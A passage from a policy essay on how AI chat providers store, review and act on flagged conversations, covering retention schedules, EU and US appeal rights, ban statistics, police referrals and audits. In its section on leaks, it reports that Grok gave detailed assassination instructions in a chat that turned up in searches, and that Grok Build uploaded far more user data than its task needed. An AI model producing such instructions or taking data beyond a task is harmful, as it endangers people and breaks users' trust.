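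Patti's view seems better suited to people who can't afford a lawyer, since they have no one to direct their research. But it protects only their preparation for a case. A message that led to the case, such as a threat, would get no protection under either ruling.

### Leaks of stored chats

Hackers and careless design can expose chats to people with no legal right to them. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* lists open databases, faulty sharing features, web trackers and exposed login details among the known causes. In January 2025, for example, security researchers found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to the internet.

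In August 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok learned that their shared conversations had turned up in Google searches. The share button created a link for the user to send to someone, but xAI also published the links on Grok's website, where search engines could find them. Fortune (2025) found that users seemingly didn't know the links were published. On its page, xAI had warned only that search engines might pick up a link if the user posted it publicly. In one exposed chat, Grok gave detailed instructions for assassinating Elon Musk, and a stranger reading it couldn't have known whether the user was joking, testing Grok or planning an attack.

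A provider may also collect far more data than it needs. In one test, the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. Deleting data limits later harm but doesn't remove copies that someone has already taken.

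None of these incidents exposed a provider's separate file of flagged chats. Such a leak could be worse for the people in it, because the provider's software would already have picked out their most alarming conversations. A blackmailer would have less searching to do, and could threaten even people whom a reviewer had later cleared.

### One wrongly flagged user

Suppose a drama teacher asks a chatbot on 1 March 2027 to help her write a monologue for a pupil playing a school gunman. Software flags the chat as a plan for an attack. A reviewer misreads it, and the provider bans her. She is busy with the play and doesn't appeal until mid-April.

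If the provider deletes flagged text after 30 days, it keeps only a note reading "credible threat of violence, confirmed by reviewer". She says the text was a script, but no one can check, and the ban may have cut her off from her own copy, much as Gaggle's software cut the photography students off from theirs.

If the provider keeps flagged conversations for two years, a different reviewer can read a banned user's whole conversation in April, see the stage directions and restore her account. But the text then stays on the provider's servers until March 2029, and a hacker might steal it in that time. If her ex-husband seeks custody of their children in 2028, his lawyer may hear about the ban and demand the chat from her.

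Keeping scores for seven years could hurt her most. From 2029 to 2034, the provider could have a score marking her as a possible attacker but no text to show why that was wrong. If her chats set off another flag in 2032, an investigator might see two warnings in five years and take the new one more seriously.

The best retention period for her therefore changes with the stage of the case. She needs the text until she has had a fair chance to appeal. Once she wins, she has good reason to want both the text and the score deleted, or at least a correction attached to the score for as long as it exists.

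### Deleting the text and keeping the decision

A provider could meet most of these needs by giving the text and the decision different lifespans. It might use rules like these, with periods that are only illustrative:

| Outcome | What happens to the text | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer dismisses the flag | The provider deletes its flagged copy within 30 days | A count of dismissed flags, without the user's identity |
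| The provider bans the user | It locks the text until six months after the ban or the end of any appeal | The rule, the date, the reason and the result of any appeal, for two years |
| The user wins an appeal | The provider deletes its flagged copy after giving her time to download it | A note that the ban was a mistake, for as long as any trace of the ban remains |
| The provider reports the user to the police | It keeps what it sent until the case ends | What it sent, to whom and why |

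The provider would also have to delete the score whenever it cleared a user. Child sexual abuse material would need separate rules because of the legal duty to preserve it.

Nobody can tell from a short decision record whether the decision was right. The provider could partly solve this by giving a banned user a copy of the flagged conversation and keeping a digital fingerprint of it. If she produced the text a year later, anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that she hadn't changed a word. The provider should add a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint and give her that value too. Otherwise, someone who stole the fingerprint of a short message could try likely sentences until one matched.

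This wouldn't work for every chat. A provider can't sensibly send a banned user another copy of instructions for making a nerve agent. It would have to keep that text in restricted storage for the appeal, or show it only to an independent reviewer.

Early deletion also makes it harder to measure how often reviewers dismiss real threats. The provider could keep a random sample of dismissed flags for a few more months, remove names and obvious identifying details, and let auditors read it. A small sample would probably contain no missed attackers, but it would show how consistently reviewers apply the rules.

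Some services already limit the customer data they keep or can access. Anthropic automatically deletes the text it stores under its 30-day rule, except flagged text, for which a wrongly flagged customer most needs a time limit. Microsoft checks Microsoft 365 Copilot for abuse in real time and has no standing access to customers' data. This leaves less data that could leak but makes gradual misuse harder to spot.

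A court can still suspend any deletion schedule, as Wang did in May 2025. If a provider had promised to erase the drama teacher's chat after 30 days, such an order would have forced it to break that promise. The May 2025 order did not affect API customers whose prompts OpenAI never stored. Sealed processing offers individuals similar protection, but it leaves a wrongly blocked user with no provider's copy to rely on.

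## Notice, appeal and outside checks

Keeping the drama teacher's conversation helps her only if someone is required to read it again, and that depends heavily on where she lives. If she lives in Lyon, EU law probably entitles her to reasons for the ban, and it gives her a right to much of what the provider holds about her. In Ohio, she would mostly have whatever the provider's terms allow.

### Reasons and complaints under EU law

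The Digital Services Act gives users three rights when a company restricts their account. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, these rights apply to different sets of companies.

| Article | Whom it binds | What a restricted user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services | A statement of reasons, no later than the day the restriction starts |
| 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | A free complaint for at least six months, which software alone can't decide |
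| 21 | Online platforms, except small firms | A hearing by a certified independent body, normally within 90 days, free or for a nominal fee |

A statement of reasons must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of software to detect the content or make the decision. "You violated our policy on violence" would hardly be enough. The drama teacher would know at once what had gone wrong if she read in the notice that a reviewer had interpreted her chat of 1 March as a plan to attack a school.

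The independent body can't force a company to restore an account. But if it sides with the user, the company pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.

These rights don't cover police referrals, because they apply only when a company restricts someone's content, payments, service or account. Article 18 requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life but doesn't require them to tell the user.

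### Which AI services the rules cover

Hosting services store what users give them, and online platforms also spread it to the public. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service for prompts, because users write them and expect to find their old chats again. Philipp Hacker and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the definition doesn't fit, since the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse's argument is stronger in the case of flagged users, because a company that bans someone over a prompt is acting on text the user wrote.

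Articles 20 and 21 probably don't cover private chats, because these don't reach the public. The articles usually do cover custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish. Someone who loses an account over a published GPT may therefore have stronger rights than someone who loses it over a private chat.

The companies are vague about how the EU Digital Services Act applies to them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ordinary chat interface among the services it reports on. Users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but the letter doesn't specify which. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

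On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The Commission called it a "hybrid service", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The new duties start in January 2027 and cover risk assessment, audits and access for researchers. They don't give banned users a new right to complain, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, not search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it remains open whether the Commission will designate the chat function itself.

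Users who have a right on paper may also wait a long time for a response. In September 2025, researchers used a 13-year-old's account in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies. The company answered one of them within two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Those were complaints about ChatGPT's answers, though, and OpenAI may handle appeals against bans better.

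### Access to data and limits on automated decisions

Article 15 of the GDPR lets employees see an employer's monitoring records. A chatbot user can also use it, even if the company took no action against her account. She can ask for a copy of her data and for details of why the company uses it, who receives it and how long it will be kept. The company normally has a month to answer. The copy should include the flagged text, the risk score and the reviewer's note.

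The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this right broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a customer of a Finnish bank could find out when and why staff had looked at his data, though not normally which employees. On that reasoning, a ChatGPT user in the EU could ask whether a reviewer had opened her chats, even if the reviewer cleared her. In a case decided in 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court decides how much it must disclose.

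Police referrals are harder to uncover this way. The GDPR doesn't count public authorities as recipients when they get data for a particular inquiry, and national laws can restrict access to protect investigations. A company that contacted the police unprompted would have some difficulty arguing that an inquiry already existed, but the courts don't seem to have ruled on this.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make them if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed, but then it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A casual user might struggle to show that losing access to a chatbot is significant enough, but a developer whose product depends on the account has a much better case.

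The closest precedent concerns Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. An AI company could face the same finding if its reviewers spent only a few seconds on each case before agreeing with a classifier.

### What US users can demand

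Most US users depend on the contract and the company's help pages for notice and appeal. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may notify" a user with reasons and "may reassess" after an appeal. In its April safety notice, OpenAI commits more firmly to reviewing appeals. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* direct users to the same content moderation page for complaints, so European users see the "may" wording even though Article 17, if it applies, requires the company to give reasons.

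According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can appeal by logging in and filling out a form. They can usually export their data too, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Users who want to contest a warning have to send an email. For API customers, warnings depend on violations across the whole account, so an app developer can get one because of what the app's users typed.

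The companies can change these practices. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, found no guaranteed warning or appeal in Anthropic's API policy. Mistakes can also affect many people at once. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developer site DEV, warns that a whole company can lose access to Claude.

OpenAI offers a separate remedy for adults whom its age-prediction system wrongly places in the teenage version of ChatGPT. They can confirm their age through Persona, a verification company, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). To correct the mistake, they have to share more information with another company.

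American courts rarely restore an account. In 2021 a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit by a writer whom Twitter had banned. A federal law protecting online services' moderation decisions blocked her claims, and Twitter's terms let it close accounts for any reason or none. Californians can at least ask larger businesses for the personal information held about them. In 2022 the state's attorney general interpreted this to include inferences a business draws about a person, and a risk score appears to be such an inference.

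### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published the longest series of figures, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which it updated in January and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | About 3% |
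| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the latest half-year, and the reversal rate more than tripled. The company may have banned more innocent users as it banned more people overall, or its reviewers may have become more generous. The totals include people who used Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so readers can learn little from them about users flagged for violence.

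OpenAI's main transparency page includes counts of government requests and child-safety reports, but not of bans or appeals. OpenAI reports complaints from EU users in separate data files. The figures in those files are easy to misread because OpenAI classifies some warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content.

Social media companies reverse their decisions far more often. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, calculated that in the second half of 2025, large services fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with published outcomes. A handful of services accounted for most of these complaints. Google Search had another 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes for them.

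Independent reviewers rule against platforms at even higher rates. Appeals Centre Europe, which published its *Transparency Report* in 2025, is one of the bodies that hear disputes under Article 21. More than three-quarters of its decisions went against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Some users won only because the platform never sent the Centre the disputed content.

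### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts and 500 of those bans are mistakes, an error rate of 5%. Of the 500 people banned by mistake, 100 appeal, and so do 400 scammers. Reviewers recognise 80 of the mistakes and reject all the other appeals, so the reversal rate is 16%. Then the scammers automate their appeals and file another 3,500. The reversal rate drops to 2%, although the company has made the same number of mistakes as before.

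Anthropic's latest figures are compatible with very different error rates. If it wrongly banned only the 42,000 people who won their appeals, about 0.4% of its bans were mistaken. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistaken. The true number could also fall outside that range, because a reviewer can reject a valid appeal or restore the account of a user who broke the rules as a second chance.

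To estimate the error rate, someone outside the company would have to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Reversal rates ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on how the parties calculated them. The Court said that bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure of whether a procedure is fair.

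### How much procedure each decision deserves

The *Mathews* case also gave American law its usual test for how much procedure the government owes someone. A federal agency had stopped a man's disability payments without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed:

- what the person stood to lose
- how likely a mistake was, and how much more procedure would reduce that risk
- what the extra procedure would cost the government

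The man lost, partly because he had already been able to respond in writing and could later have a full hearing and recover his payments if he won. The Court also thought that medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for such decisions, and that a hearing matters more when a decision depends on someone's credibility.

The test is a good analogy, though it doesn't bind AI companies. Disputes over violence flags are closer to credibility disputes than to medical ones. The decision usually depends on what the user meant, so asking the user is more valuable.

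A warning does a user little harm, so the company need only give her a reason and an easy way to reply. But if warnings count towards a ban, the company should let her contest each one when she gets it, while she still remembers the conversation.

Holding a hearing before every ban would take too much staff time. Spending 20 minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans before acting would have taken about 3.8 million hours, or more than 4,000 people working full-time for six months. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 150 people over the same period. Acting first and reviewing afterwards is therefore reasonable for most bans, provided the review is quick and the user can keep her files. Anthropic could still ask for an explanation before banning someone with a long, harmless history over an ambiguous message.

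A police referral can do the most damage and is the hardest to undo, but asking a possible attacker to explain himself first would tip him off. Constitutional law sometimes allows the government to act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's inspectors seize and destroy suspect food before its owner had a hearing, because he could sue afterwards. A wrongly reported chatbot user usually has no comparable remedy, so the check before the referral matters more.

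Since the user can't speak for himself at that point, a second reviewer could speak for him. The second reviewer would read the conversation without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion and look for the best innocent explanation. If OpenAI spent ten hours on each of 2,000 cases a quarter, about ten times as many as it now refers, the work would take about 45 people. That seems affordable for a company with more than a billion users.

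When an attack may be minutes away, the company should call the police first, do the second review immediately afterwards, and tell the police if the second reviewer disagrees. In the South Korean case, officers reached the man's flat eight days after his threats, so the company would have had plenty of time to send a correction.

### Telling someone about a referral

Cheon and colleagues recommend notifying users once the danger has passed, which none of the six companies they studied promises to do. A company could delay or omit notice if it would obstruct an investigation, increase the risk or break a legal duty of confidentiality, but would have to record why. They present notice as a recommendation rather than a legal requirement because none of the American rules they compared requires it without a request. Health privacy law comes close, since patients can ask for a list of certain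 disclosures, including those made to prevent a serious threat.

After a US wiretap ends, a judge normally has to ensure that the people named in the order get notice within 90 days, but can postpone it for good cause. Federal law also forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious transactions, and that ban has no end date. The wiretap rule is the better model for referrals over an imminent attack, because these should lead to an investigation or be closed much sooner than money-laundering inquiries, which can last for years.

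The Florida analyst's case is a good argument for delaying notice. If OpenAI had told him about the referral before deputies spoke to his former girlfriend, he might have guessed that she would be a witness and gone to find her. A company should therefore check with the police before sending any notice, and the police should have time to warn a possible victim.

Secrecy is harder to justify once officers have decided that someone is harmless. The South Korean man learned of the report when police arrived at his flat. Someone whose name the police only looked up and filed might never learn of it, and so could not correct the file before another officer relied on it. Canada's rule of prompt written notice avoids that problem but makes little allowance for a case like the analyst's.

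The company may not know when the danger has ended, because police don't always report back. A fixed deadline would solve this. The company would send the notice after 90 days unless the police gave an independent reviewer a specific reason to wait. Fear of complaints or bad publicity would not qualify as a reason.

### Access logs and audits

The access logs that OpenAI and Anthropic keep deter snooping only if someone outside the review team checks them. An auditor could match each entry to a flag, an appeal or a support request, and ask about any that had no match. The auditor could usually do this without reading the conversations.

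Auditors need to reread some cases, ideally before they learn what the company decided, because they can't tell from a log whether a reviewer understood what she read.

The EU's strictest tier requires a yearly independent audit, and OpenAI will face one for ChatGPT. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, auditors of other large services gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties in the 2024/2025 round, and complaint handling under Article 20 was among the main problems.

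It isn't clear how closely ChatGPT's auditors will examine police referrals. OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights, which plainly include wrongful referrals. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and a threat typed in a private chat may not involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. If so, approved outside researchers could also request data on how well its safeguards work.

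### Published error rates and the Community Safety Report

EU law requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. The requirement covers only software, so a company could comply without publishing anything about its human reviewers' mistakes.

OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report could fill part of the gap in early 2027. The company has said it will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, and how effective its safeguards are. But Rijo notes that it hasn't undertaken to publish the number of bans, the number of chats it ended automatically or the error rate of its age prediction. (It hasn't quite settled on a name either, since the same announcement also calls it a "Community Safeguards Report".)

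The report would be much more useful if an outsider chose the cases. Any company that picks its own examples will be tempted to choose the attacks it helped to stop. Readers would learn more from 20 randomly chosen referrals, each with a sentence on what the police found, than from 20 success stories.

### Studying misuse without reading individual chats

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups with too few users, and another automated check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Analysts then see a map of topics, such as help with CVs.

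In a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Anthropic has also used Clio to check its other detectors, which had wrongly flagged job seekers who pasted in their CVs, programmers with security questions, and players describing fights in Dungeons & Dragons. The company could correct such errors for thousands of people without waiting for them to appeal. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, and removed them. The system evidently lets authorised staff trace some groups back to accounts, so the privacy it offers depends on who has that access.

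Clio can't replace the review of individual flags, because one person planning an attack won't form a group, and the minimum group size that protects privacy would hide him. It is better suited to finding which kinds of harmless conversation a violence classifier repeatedly flags by mistake. Auditors could then sample more of those conversations.

### One possible design

A provider could combine these safeguards in one procedure, and apply it to users everywhere:

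1. Every warning names the rule and identifies the message. The user can reply, and the warning expires after six months if nothing else happens.
2. Every ban comes with the kind of reasons that Article 17 requires and a copy of the flagged conversation, unless the text itself is dangerous.
3. On appeal, a new reviewer reads the conversation before seeing the first decision, and answers within two weeks.
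4. A user who loses can go to an independent body, whose ruling on the account binds the company.
5. Before a referral, a second reviewer looks for an innocent explanation. The company corrects mistakes with the police and tells the user after 90 days unless the independent reviewer allows a delay.
6. Every six months, auditors examine all referrals, the access log, and random samples of bans and dismissed flags. They publish the error rates themselves.

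The provider would delete the text once these steps were complete, on a schedule like the one already described for the drama teacher.

She would receive the reasons on 1 March, and even if she waited until mid-April to appeal, she would have an answer by the end of April. The outside body would cost a provider of Anthropic's size a modest amount. If one in ten of the 356,000 people whose appeals failed in early 2026 had gone to it, at an assumed $100 a case, the bill would have been about $3.6 million for the half-year. Appeals from scammers would raise that figure, so the company would need a quick way to reject automated appeals without shutting out real people.

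The design also reduces privacy, because a second reviewer, an appeal reviewer and an auditor might all read a conversation that one person reads now.

People who want more reporting would object mainly to the delays and the notices. A second reviewer may persuade the company not to make a referral that would have saved someone, and a man who learns that he was reported may blame his former girlfriend. These critics could fairly ask that the second reviewer also be able to reopen dismissed cases, so that the extra check doesn't favour only the user.

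Supporters of rare referrals would like much of this design, but it has no criteria for which facts justify a call to the police. A company could follow all six steps and still report people on vague grounds. These supporters would want the company to publish its criteria first, since the second reviewer and the auditors would otherwise have no fixed standard to apply.

People who want sealed conversations think the whole procedure repairs damage that a company could have avoided by never reading the chat, and gives the company a reason to keep readable text and show it to more people. They might accept a smaller version for when software in a sealed system wrongly blocks someone. The user could then choose whether to send the company her own copy of the conversation for a person to review.
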